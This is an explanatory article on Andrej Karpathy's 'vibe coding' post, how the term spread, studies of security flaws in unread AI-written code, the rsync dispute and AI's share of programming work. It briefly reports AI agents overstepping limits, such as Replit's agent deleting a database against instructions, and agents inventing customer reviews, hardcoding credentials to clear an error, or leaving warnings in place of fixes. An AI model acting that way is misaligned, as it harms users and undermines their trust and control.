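# Andrej Karpathy's "vibe coding" post and the debate over AI-automated programming

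## What Karpathy's post said and what "vibe coding" came to mean

Vibe coding is a way of building software in which a person tells an AI system what to make, accepts the code without reading it, and judges the result by running it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named the practice in a short post on X on 2 February 2025. Within weeks, people were using the name for much more than he had described. It has since been used in three larger debates, over whether unread code is worse and less secure, whether AI can take over programming, and whether automated programming leads to automated AI research. Because the name now covers more than one practice, settling these debates requires knowing which one the evidence is about.

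Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) reports that he later helped lead the team behind Tesla's Autopilot, returned to OpenAI, left again and started a company for AI and education. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) placed him on the team responsible for the training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. This background matters for reading the post because it shows that he did not need AI to write a web app for him.

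A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write prose or program code on request. Early LLM coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, launched in 2021, suggested the rest of a line as the programmer typed. Later tools took whole requests in plain English and changed the project's files directly. The tool shows each change as a diff, a display of the lines removed and added, which the programmer reads and then accepts or rejects. If someone asks for half as much empty space beside a menu, the diff might show a line containing the number 16 replaced by the same line with an 8. A coding agent edits files, runs the program and its tests, reads the results and continues until it stops or someone stops it.

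### The post of 2 February 2025

Karpathy was using Composer, a feature of the AI code editor Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. He spoke his requests aloud through SuperWhisper, which turns speech into text, and barely touched the keyboard. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the short post in full.

Karpathy asks Cursor for things that are often trivial, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, which he is too lazy to find in the code. Cursor produces a diff, and he presses "Accept All" without reading it. If an error message comes up when he runs the program, he pastes it back to the model with no comment, and usually that fixes it. When it doesn't, he works around the bug or asks for random changes until it goes away. The code grows beyond what he understands, and he doesn't spend the time it would take to read through it and catch up. Later writers kept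 returning to his advice to "forget that the code even exists".

Someone who programs this way checks the code only by running it. They can complain to the model about a fault that shows on the screen, and the model will probably fix it, but a hidden fault, such as a page that exposes other people's data, stays in. Karpathy also copied error messages from the program to the model by hand. Coding agents now do this themselves, so a person who vibe codes with an agent has even less contact with the code than Karpathy had.

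He also set a limit, calling the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and claiming at most that the result "mostly works". The limit comes near the end of the post, and later users of the term often dropped it, but much of the argument depends on it. Unlike a payroll system, a throwaway project doesn't have to be maintained next year, has hardly any users besides its author, and takes up only an evening of the author's time if it has a bug, so it is sensible not to read the code.

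### How the word spread

The journalist Kevin Roose introduced the term to a general audience in a New York Times column on 27 February 2025, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Not a Coder?* (2025). Roose could not write a line of Python, but he had used tools such as Cursor, Replit and Bolt to make what he called "software for one": a podcast transcriber, a site for checking whether a piece of furniture would fit in his car, and LunchBox Buddy, which used a photo of his fridge to suggest a school lunch for his son, such as a turkey sandwich. He built LunchBox Buddy in about ten minutes.

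Other attempts went worse. Roose struggled for weeks with a program to answer his email, and when he tried to build a website for a local tyre shop, the AI put invented customer reviews on the testimonials page. He concluded, much as Karpathy had, that the method was probably best for hobby projects. But unlike Karpathy, who chose not to read the code, Roose did not know how to read it.

By the end of March, the term "vibe coding" was spreading beyond the throwaway weekend projects Karpathy had described. Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work of a hundred* (2025) applied it to companies and the products they sell.

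Dictionaries then defined the term, and their wording shows the drift in its meaning fairly well. Merriam-Webster's *vibe coding* (2025), a slang entry last updated on 8 March, described writing code "in a somewhat careless fashion", without needing to understand how it works and with some bugs expected. The editors added that the meaning of such a new word might well change. In September, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) gave a milder definition, in which the coder attends to what the program should do and not to the details of the code. Collins made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year on 6 November, from a shortlist of ten that BBC's *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* (2025) describes. The Collins definition, as quoted in The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary* (2025), covers software development that "turns natural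 language into computer code using AI". It doesn't mention leaving the code unread, so it fits a professional who checks every line as well as it fits Roose.

*Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, an explainer for computing professionals in Communications of the ACM, uses "vibe coding" in the loose sense and cites trials with about 5,000 developers, in which those who had an AI assistant completed over 25% more tasks. The assistant was Copilot, which suggested completions to working programmers. The trials therefore tested AI-assisted programming, meaning any programming in which an LLM writes some of the code, and provide very little evidence about people who accept whole programs unread.

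### One condition

Willison had been defending the narrow sense since early March 2025. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), he defined vibe coding as building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes. If you reviewed the LLM's code, tested it thoroughly and could explain to someone else how it works, he considered that software development, and it didn't matter that an LLM had written the code. Elsewhere he called this using the LLM as a typing assistant.

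The term's only condition is that nobody reads the code. It doesn't matter how much of the code the LLM wrote, how skilled the person prompting it is, or whether the program turns out well.

Willison still urged other programmers to try vibe coding, because it taught them what the models could and could not do, and he had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments himself. But he recommended it for low-stakes projects. He warned about passwords and access keys, private data, and paid services without a spending cap, having seen stories of people who ran up thousands of dollars in charges. He advised anyone planning to share a vibe-coded program to ask someone more experienced to look at it first.

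Four days later, Willison (2025) complained in *Semantic Diffusion* that he was losing the argument over what "vibe coding" meant. He took the title from a phrase that the software writer Martin Fowler coined in 2006. Semantic diffusion happens when a term with a good definition spreads to people who never took in the definition, until the term is too vague to be useful. Willison complained that readers had not got to the end of Karpathy's post.

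Karpathy replied in a relaxed tone that definitions would take time to settle. He used the term for the times he felt like the dog in a well-known animation, inspecting a car engine with no idea what it is doing. He gave an iOS app he had made the night before as a good example. But his post is a poor guide to how he usually programmed, even in early 2025, because he said he rarely went "full out vibe coding". More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

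Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had worked at Google Brain, disliked the name itself. He said at a conference in May 2025 that it misled people into thinking engineers just go with the vibes, when a day of coding with AI was "a deeply intellectual exercise" that left him exhausted (Slashdot, *Andrew Ng Says Vibe Coding is a Bad Name*). His complaint is fair when applied to the loose sense of the term but not the narrow one, because Karpathy did mean going with the vibes, and his procedure leaves out the work that tires Ng. O'Reilly's *We keep renaming AI coding. Here's what I'd call it*, a 2026 essay by a developer who teaches vibe coding, argues more persuasively that the name is a good one for a specific practice and that the trouble starts when people apply it to the whole job.

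By then, programmers had a reason to stretch the term. Coding agents had improved so much around the end of 2025 that many programmers let LLMs write all their code and needed a name for this. In *Vibe Coding*, published in May, Fowler (2026) keeps to the narrow definition, in which you prompt an LLM, try out what it builds and prompt for changes, without looking at any of the code. He thinks the key words in Karpathy's post are those about forgetting that the code exists. Programmers who leave all the writing to an LLM but review the code and care about its internal structure have not forgotten it, and Fowler calls their work "agentic programming". He concedes that many people now call both "vibe coding", but thinks the distinction is worth keeping because the two differ in use and consequences. He would reserve vibe coding for disposable software used by its author or a small group who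 accept the risks.

### Hard cases

The condition about reading is easy to apply to Roose's lunch app, but harder when someone has checked the code in some way other than reading it. It helps to distinguish who wrote the code, who read it, and who is responsible if it fails.

Karpathy himself supplied a good test case in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about nanochat in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*. Nanochat is Karpathy's program of around 8,000 lines for training a small ChatGPT-style model. One component, the tokenizer, cuts text into the short pieces that an LLM works on. Karpathy already had a Python version that he fully understood, and he wanted a faster one in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. He said there was "a bit of vibe coding going on" in the Rust, but he had tests and could go by the Python version.

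Whatever part of the Rust he left unread meets the condition, so the label fits. His check was much stronger than the one in the February post, however. With a trusted version to hand, a programmer can put the same text through both programs and compare the output, on as many texts as patience allows. A mismatch exposes a fault that nobody would notice by watching an app run. The comparison is silent about inputs that nobody tries and about anything besides the output, but for a tokenizer the output is most of what matters. Two programs can be equally unread and carry very different risks. (Karpathy was loose with the word in the same interview, incidentally. He used "vibe coding" for typing a request and letting the model carry it out, and did not mention whether anyone reads the result.)

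Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, published some digital audio effects as a hobby project in January 2026. He wrote the C code himself but used Google's Antigravity for a Python tool that displays the audio samples. It's FOSS's *Even Linux Creator Linus Torvalds is Using AI to Code in 2026* (2026) quotes his notes, which describe the tool as "basically written by vibe-coding". He knew little Python and had previously searched the web and copied what he found, but now he had "cut out the middle-man -- me". This is close to the use Karpathy had in mind, a low-stakes side project whose result the author can judge by looking at it. Torvalds did not say whether he read the Python, so it may not be vibe coding in the strict sense. The example shows that the label applies to a piece of code rather than to a programmer or a whole project, since one small repository held both kinds.

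The O'Reilly essay recommends having several models review the same code, because they fail differently and one will often find what the others missed. If "nobody" means no person, a program that only AI has read is still vibe-coded. Willison's test gives the same result, since it depends on whether the programmer could explain the code to someone else. The review may well remove bugs, but it can't supply information the models were never given. The essay's author once vibe-coded an app to track a bus in Brooklyn, and it worked on the first try, except that it predicted buses going in the opposite direction. The code was sound, but the AI had picked the wrong stop, and it took someone waiting for the bus to notice the mistake.

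The sources agree most about who is responsible for the code. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said that on a busy day he directs thousands or tens of thousands of agents. No one could read everything that many agents produce. According to the essay, Cherny is still responsible for what they ship, because an agent cannot hold responsibility. The same is true of both vibe coding and the most careful engineering, so responsibility does not distinguish them.

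### "Agentic engineering"

A year after the post, on 4 February 2026, Karpathy looked back on it in another, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints in full. The original had been a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet", he wrote, and now Wikipedia's article on vibe coding was longer than its article on him. He explained the old limit by the old models. In early 2025 LLMs were weak enough that people mostly vibe coded for fun, on demos and explorations, and "it almost worked". By 2026 working through LLM agents was becoming the default for professionals, with more oversight and scrutiny. (Later that month he dated the change to December 2025, before which, in his view, coding agents basically did not work.)

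He proposed the name "agentic engineering" for this professional practice. He chose "agentic" because 99% of the time people no longer write the code directly, but direct agents and oversee their work. He called it "engineering" because it involves expertise that a person can learn and improve. He said the aim was to gain the leverage of agents without any compromise on quality.

Others had already proposed rival names. Willison had tried to reclaim "vibe" for serious work in *Vibe engineering* (October 2025). In *Agentic Engineering*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) wrote that he liked the idea but thought the word had too many unwanted associations, and he imagined how a chief technology officer would react to hearing that someone was "vibe engineering" the payment system. Osmani welcomed Karpathy's term the day it appeared.

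Karpathy wanted a name that would set the professional practice apart from vibe coding, and two months later he was still using both terms. His text doesn't support the O'Reilly essay's claim that he was declaring the earlier one obsolete. In April 2026 remarks that Dubach quotes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that vibe coding raises the floor for what everyone can do in software, while agentic engineering preserves the quality bar that professional software already had. "You're still responsible for your software just as before," he added.

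The new term adds a standard for the result and a person who oversees the work, but it doesn't specify how much of the code that person must read. Osmani set a strict requirement: developers should write a plan first, review the agent's code as rigorously as a colleague's, test relentlessly, and leave out any module they can't explain. Code produced this way more than meets Willison's test.

By May, Willison himself had stopped reviewing every line his agents wrote, even for production software, as he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026). If he asks Claude Code for a routine piece of a web service, one that runs a database query and returns the results, he knows it will get it right, and he has it add tests and documentation. He compared this to relying on another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would open only when something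 broke. The comparison bothered him because Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. By his own 2025 definition, the code he doesn't read is vibe-coded. He also worried that each time unread code turns out to be right, he becomes a little more likely to trust the model at the wrong moment.

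## Whether unread code is worse or less secure

Willison worried about trusting a model at the wrong moment. Critics of vibe coding argue more broadly that LLMs write code with flaws, and that if nobody reads the code, any flaws a trial run doesn't reveal will remain until an outsider finds them. The critics worry most about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone read, change or disrupt things they should not be able to.

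### How a flaw survives a trial run

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, reproduce the sign-in code of a public web app. The server receives an email address and a password, looks up the account for that address and signs the visitor in without checking the password. According to a comment beside the code, the user table has no password field yet. The comment ends, "For now, just log them in."

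The owner tests the app by entering an email address and a password, and gets into the right account. Only a wrong password would expose the fault, and few people think to try one on their own app. Meanwhile, anyone who knows a customer's email address can get into that customer's account. Someone reading the code would need no security training to catch this, because the comment is in plain English.

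Other flaws are hard to see even for someone who reads the code. Suppose a site shows a customer's invoice at a web address ending in 41. The server checks that the visitor has signed in but not that invoice 41 is theirs, so any customer can change the number to 42 and read another customer's invoice. An owner with one test account will never notice, and someone reading the code has to notice that a check is missing. Security specialists call this broken access control, and it was the largest group of flaws that Deng and colleagues found. One of their cases was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information.

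The best-known example is Lovable, a Swedish service that builds web apps from descriptions. In May 2025, 170 of 1,645 apps made with it had a flaw that let anyone see personal information. According to the official vulnerability record that Deng and colleagues cite, the databases behind such sites didn't adequately restrict which rows each visitor could read. The count covers one kind of flaw on one service in early 2025, so it can't be used to estimate how many vibe-coded apps leak data.

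People also cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's AI agent deleted a database although its user, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had told it to make no changes. Reading the app's code would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent had permission to alter live data. The remedy is to withhold that permission and keep backups.

### Two studies from 2026

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) directly compared vibe-coded code with other code. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, up to September 2026. The developers had all installed a tool that logs what their coding agents do and which lines the agents write, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for risky patterns without running it, before and after each commit (a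 saved batch of changes) and counted the new warnings in the changed files.

Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for commits that a person wrote alone.

The comparison behind this apparently large gap has several weaknesses. Each finding is a warning and may be harmless. A third of the findings came from one rule, which flags build scripts that refer to an outside tool by a label the tool's owner could later attach to different code. That is a real risk, but it doesn't expose customers' data the way a missing password check does. Searches for risky patterns are also bad at detecting missing checks.

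The overall rate was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. An average that low is possible only if vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, although 41% of the sessions were vibe-coded. The human-only commits must have been huge. Huge commits often include copied libraries or data files that nobody typed, which would make human programmers look safer than they are.

Deng and colleagues looked at finished apps instead. They collected 9,041 open-source apps built with Claude Code or Lovable, found 984 live web apps among them, and picked 200 of those at random. Two AI agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each app with two sets of security instructions. Another agent tested whether the suspected flaws were exploitable, and two of the authors had to agree on each flaw that remained. The team confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated 65.77% of them critical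 or high. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability.

The study has no control group of human-written apps, so it cannot show that vibe-coded apps are worse. An equally thorough audit might find vulnerabilities in most small companies' websites. Still, an app like the ones studied probably has some if it goes online without an audit.

Neither team recorded whether anyone read the code. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. Deng and colleagues require that AI wrote the first commit and at least 90% of both commits and lines. A professional who reviewed every line of an agent's work would count as a vibe coder under both definitions. In SWE-chat, users corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported that it had failed, after roughly 46% of prompts, whether or not they were vibe coding. They were clearly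 checking something, though perhaps only what appeared on the screen. Even the "human-only" programmers used an agent to help them understand code and find bugs.

There is better evidence about reading in the way Deng and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities by cause:

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the user never asked for | 658 (55.5%) |
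| Demo-oriented design | Placeholder security, good enough for a demo, goes live | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the app and misses others | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects | A fix for a visible error weakens or bypasses a protection | 100 (8.4%) |
| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 (6.1%) |
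| Forgotten obligations | Code marked as unfinished goes live unfinished | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions | The user's own instructions are unsafe | 9 (0.8%) |

The missing password check is a forgotten obligation. One would expect the procedure in Karpathy's post to cause function-fix side effects, because the user pastes in an error message and is satisfied when the error goes away. In one app, the agent got round a sign-in error by adding a second way to sign in, with the credentials written into the code. An attentive reader could catch many flaws of these kinds. But more than half of the vulnerabilities were missing protections that nobody had asked for, and a reader can catch those only by knowing what should be there, so someone like Roose would gain little from reading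 the code.

Deng and colleagues then tested what could have prevented the vulnerabilities. For 70 of them, they restored the code to its state just before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight set-ups. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request in a beginner's words, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Saying that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and giving the agent security instructions cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its changes cut it only to 23.8%.

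Using a stronger model did not always help. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the flaw in 39.5% of runs, but the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at 26.2%, did no better than Terra. The worst result, 45.7%, came from a long prompt full of technical instructions, apparently because the agent followed them closely and used less of its own judgment. All these figures concern flaws that an agent had already produced once, so they overstate the risk for an average feature. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the danger in its log. Often it had left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, which would not help a user who read neither.

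Two companies that profit from worry about code security published similar findings in 2025. Veracode, which sells security testing, reported in October that over three years LLMs had become far better at writing working code, but the code had generally not become more secure. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests (proposed changes) in December and reported 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities in those with an AI co-author. Because pull requests normally go to a reviewer, CodeRabbit's sample is poor evidence about unread code.

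### The rsync dispute

The loudest argument of 2026 was about rsync, which probably doesn't meet the definition of vibe-coded software. Rsync copies files between computers, and many people's backups depend on it. On 20 May its maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, released version 3.4.3, which fixed six vulnerabilities but broke some users' incremental backups. Users noticed that Claude had co-written dozens of recent commits, and one used profanity in a GitHub post asking him not to vibe code the software.

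Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* quotes the reply from Tridgell, a programmer with 40 years' experience who had used AI to help write a new test suite. He said that he designed the suite first, left the "grunt work" to the AI and "reviewed every part of it myself". He admitted that the release broke some valid but uncommon uses, which neither the existing tests nor his manual checks had covered. According to the rsync project, a security release cannot go through wide public testing beforehand.

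The critics' concern about the volume of changes was reasonable. OSnews put the recent changes at 16,000 lines added and 6,000 removed within a few weeks, in a program of about 65,000 lines. Anyone would find it hard to review code carefully at that speed, although the line count doesn't show that Tridgell failed to do so.

Purslane (2026), in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, counted bugs per ten commits in every release. Version 3.4.3 scored 6.76, worse than about three-quarters of earlier releases but within the usual range. The method favours new releases because Purslane assigns most bug reports to whichever version was the newest at the time. The worst version, 3.4.1, was the newest for fifteen months and was assigned 102 bugs, while 3.4.3 had been out for only a few weeks and had 23. The count therefore can't rule out that Claude increased bugs, and two Claude-assisted releases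 are too few to do so anyway.

Tridgell's defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that human code is also flawed. Stapelberg (2026), who wrote a version of rsync in another programming language, recalls that researchers published six vulnerabilities in the original in January 2025. Some let an attacker run any code, and all were found before Claude's first commits. Tridgell turned to AI because he was getting so many security reports, many of them AI-generated. In August, Tridgell (2026) announced the next big batch of repairs in *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs* (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities).

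So comparing vibe-coded software with flawless software isn't useful, and the 91.0% figure alone proves little about AI. The reply doesn't refute the SWE-chat result, in which human-written code had fewer findings per line, but that comparison is too rough to show how much worse the vibe-coded lines were.

### Whether testing can replace reading

If Tridgell's account is right, the rsync bugs got past a very experienced reader, and a broader set of tests would have caught them. The project reached the same conclusion and greatly expanded its tests for version 3.5. Some programmers go further and argue that automated checks can replace reading the code.

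An ordinary test runs the program on one example and compares the result with the right answer. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that must always hold, and software looks for inputs that break the rule. Anthropic, which built an AI agent to find bugs this way, gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers, where the rule is that no number in the result may be larger than the one after it.

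All of these check far more cases than a person could by eye, but somebody still has to choose the right rule. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would pass Anthropic's example, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Similarly, a simple test could check that a wrong password never opens an account, but only if the owner or the agent thought to write it, so an owner who stops reading the code should still read the tests.

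AI review needs less foresight from the user, and the best evidence that it works comes from the same study that found so many vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues tested their AI audit on Juice Shop, a practice app with known vulnerabilities, and it found 95.70% of them. Two outside security researchers then reviewed 20 of the study's repositories without seeing the AI's reports, and found nothing the audit had missed. False alarms were also manageable, since the human reviewers confirmed about 92% of the findings that remained after the AI filtered its own results. The audits averaged less than 40 minutes of computing time per app.

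The evidence supports the claim that a dedicated AI audit can find vulnerabilities about as well as an expert reader, and it will do much better than an owner who can't read code. But somebody has to run the audit and act on it. The replay experiment showed that prompting the agent to review its own changes is a poor substitute.

Human review can also suffer when AI writes the code. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Højberg, who complained that reviewers were becoming "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last". Programmers skimmed Claude's code and passed it on to colleagues, who read it and found unused functions and nonexistent libraries.

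### Code that someone has to change later

A secure program can still be hard to maintain. Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, two Austria-based engineers, built Pi, the software at the core of the popular AI agent OpenClaw. In *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, they told the Wall Street Journal columnist Mims (2026) that companies were gaining speed now but would face bugs, outages and technical debt later. Technical debt is the accumulated shortcuts that make each further change slower. Both men use AI for tedious work, but they object to prompting in place of design and testing. Zechner expects agents to become much less useful once a vibe-coded product reaches a certain size.

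Zechner's main example was Claude Code, which he called "one of the most broken pieces of software I've ever used". Catherine Wu, who heads the product at Anthropic, answered that the flickering screen he disliked resulted from the team's rush to add features and was largely fixed. She also said that the median user's usage had risen from 20 minutes a day to 20 hours a week within a year. People will evidently tolerate some sloppiness in a tool they find useful. Rohan Varma of OpenAI told Mims that the company's coding tool, Codex, can now check AI-written code, but that human engineers remain responsible for reviewing it in critical systems.

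The warning rests on the two engineers' experience, and the more detailed evidence is also anecdotal. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe building a code-analysis tool by vibe coding. The first screens took minutes. Then the results failed to display, and each request for a repair added hundreds of lines without solving the problem. Someone then read the code and found a simple mismatch between the part that sent the data and the part that received it. The paper dates from December 2025, and newer agents may well find such a mismatch unaided, so the episode doesn't establish a permanent limit.

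Companies also run plenty of old human-written code that nobody fully understands. The newsletter writer Timothy B. Lee told Mims that they get by on the unwritten knowledge of the programmers who maintain it. A vibe-coded program has no such programmer from the start. Whether this matters depends on how well an agent can work out the program's purpose from the code alone, and many decisions in a long-lived business system were made for reasons that the code doesn't record.

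### The effect on open source

Vibe-coded programs also depend on libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain and often give away. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at several universities, uses an economic model to argue that fewer libraries could be available in future. Vibe coding raises productivity by making it easier to build on open-source code. But when an agent chooses and installs the library, the user has less contact with the project, and maintainers whose income depends on that contact earn less. In the model, fewer people then start or share projects, the quality of the available code falls, and these losses outweigh the gain in productivity.

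The result depends on maintainers earning their returns only through direct contact with users, for instance when a visitor to the project's website buys support. It doesn't follow for a maintainer whose employer pays for the work. Maintainers also work for recognition and job prospects, which may suffer as well, but that is harder to quantify, according to the paper. Tridgell fits the model poorly because he is retired and wants to go sailing.

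There is more direct evidence for his complaint, which was about workload. The cURL project, which makes a widely used download tool, stopped paying for reported vulnerabilities after AI-generated reports multiplied. Zechner had to ban a programmer whose agent was filing bogus error reports without the programmer's knowledge. In both cases, AI used up maintainers' time, which is a different problem from lost income and exists whether or not the model is right.

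### Software that nobody needs to keep

Karpathy's reply that vibe coding is reasonable for throwaway projects is the easiest to accept. Waseem and colleagues likewise find vibe coding well suited to internal tools, mock-ups and proofs of concept.

But security depends less on how long an app lasts than on who can reach it and what it holds. Bad code in a lunch planner that runs only on its author's laptop poses little security risk. If the planner has a public address and a sign-in page, a stranger could copy its list of users even if it is online only for a weekend. Small apps are not necessarily safe either. In the study by Deng and colleagues, apps of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 in apps of more than 20,000 lines.

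## Whether AI agents can take over programming

Some leading companies now let AI write most of their new code despite the risk of such flaws. When people say that AI is taking over programming, some mean that it writes most of the code, some that it saves programmers time, and some that it can do the programmer's whole job. They often cite evidence for one of these claims to support another. AI probably does save time, though nobody has good measurements of how much. Agents can do a surprising amount of a programmer's job when there is a reliable way to check the result, but even then people still have plenty to do.

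### Who writes the lines

In March 2025, a month after Karpathy's post, the start-up investor Y Combinator reported that a quarter of the companies in its latest batch had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

Amodei was too early, at least for the industry as a whole. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50% that autumn. The company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had written or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of their code in 2025. But Amodei was right that AI's share would grow. Google reached 75% by April 2026, with engineers approving the code. Ghosh (2026), in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, reports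 that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new production code.

Lines of code are a poor measure of work. Suppose a programmer spends a day tracing a fault and fixes it by changing one line, and an agent then writes 99 lines of tests in a minute. AI has written 99% of the new code, but the programmer did most of the work. Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes up 30% of a programmer's week and AI does all of it instantly, the other 70% remains, so the programmer gets only about 1.4 times as much done. To save more time, AI has to help with deciding what to build, finding out why something broke and checking that a change is safe.

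Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, said in June 2026 that "coding is no longer the bottleneck". According to the headline of Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, engineers there ship eight times more code per quarter. If Fung is right, eight times the code won't produce eight times the useful software, because something other than coding now limits the team's output.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which gives a better idea of how much of the work AI does. Research and development includes more than programming, so the 26% and the 80% don't measure the same thing, but they show how much writing code can differ from leading a project.

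Microsoft's .NET team found that a coding agent made 878, or 22.2%, of the 3,960 pull requests from the company and the agent combined. The team warned that this figure overstated the agent's share of the work, because its changes tended to be narrower than human programmers' changes. The agent's success rate was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's staff, but this comparison is also unreliable because people chose which tasks to give the agent.

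OpenAI describes a project that began with no human-written code and grew to about a million lines in five months. A small team, which started with three engineers, directed Codex and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. AI writes nearly all the code in a project like this no matter how much work the engineers do, so its share of the lines doesn't measure how much work is left for them.

### Whether AI saves time

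The best-known evidence on how AI affects programming time is a randomised trial published in July 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large ones into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

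The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, much the same tools as Karpathy in his post. But three-quarters of them told METR that they read every line of AI-generated code, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so the trial tested AI-assisted programming rather than vibe coding. Fortune reports that they had five years of experience on average. They were also working on projects they already knew well, where AI could help them less than it would help someone like Roose.

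METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table converts the results of both trials to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | 76 | |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 | |
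| Measured, early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both of the later intervals include 100 minutes, so the results are compatible with AI making no difference. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks in case METR made them do those tasks without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so a potential saving of 90% never entered the data. Some developers also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

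This reluctance does not prove that AI helps, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them while it was slowing them down. In a METR survey in 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier, and METR warned that such answers may not reflect reality. The doubling is a guess, but the upward trend is plausible, especially given how much the agents have improved.

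### Why programming came early

METR's second trial began four months before coding agents became useful, by Karpathy's account. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he noted a number of caveats.

Karpathy said in a talk that April that he had kept asking for larger pieces of code, they kept coming out fine, and he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected one. An LLM cleaned up the transcript he posted (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*), so the wording may not be exactly his. He was on a break that December and had more time than usual to experiment, which may have made the change seem more sudden to him. But Willison independently puts the turning point at almost the same time, in November.

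Karpathy argues that AI learned to program so early because programming is highly verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the results automatically, easily and many times over. In November 2025 he set three conditions for a task that an AI can practise. The task has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each one.

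Programming is well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its successful kinds of attempt more likely. If a bug in a program makes a test fail, a computer can restore the same broken program for every attempt, apply the model's fix and check whether the test passes. Nobody has to read the thousands of failures. An essay is just as easy to start again, but a computer cannot reliably test whether it is good.

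Karpathy has since acknowledged that verifiability only partly explains why models are good at programming. AI companies also put more effort into training models for it because businesses pay well for programming. Models stay weak at other tasks that may be just as easy to check because no company has made the effort to train them for those tasks.

The same explanation suggests where agents will go wrong, since a test rewards only what it checks. Karpathy had an agent build the payment system for MenuGen, his app that shows pictures of the dishes on a menu. The agent matched purchases to user accounts by email address, but customers can pay with one address and sign in with another. A test that used the same address for both would have passed.

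### Two rewrites

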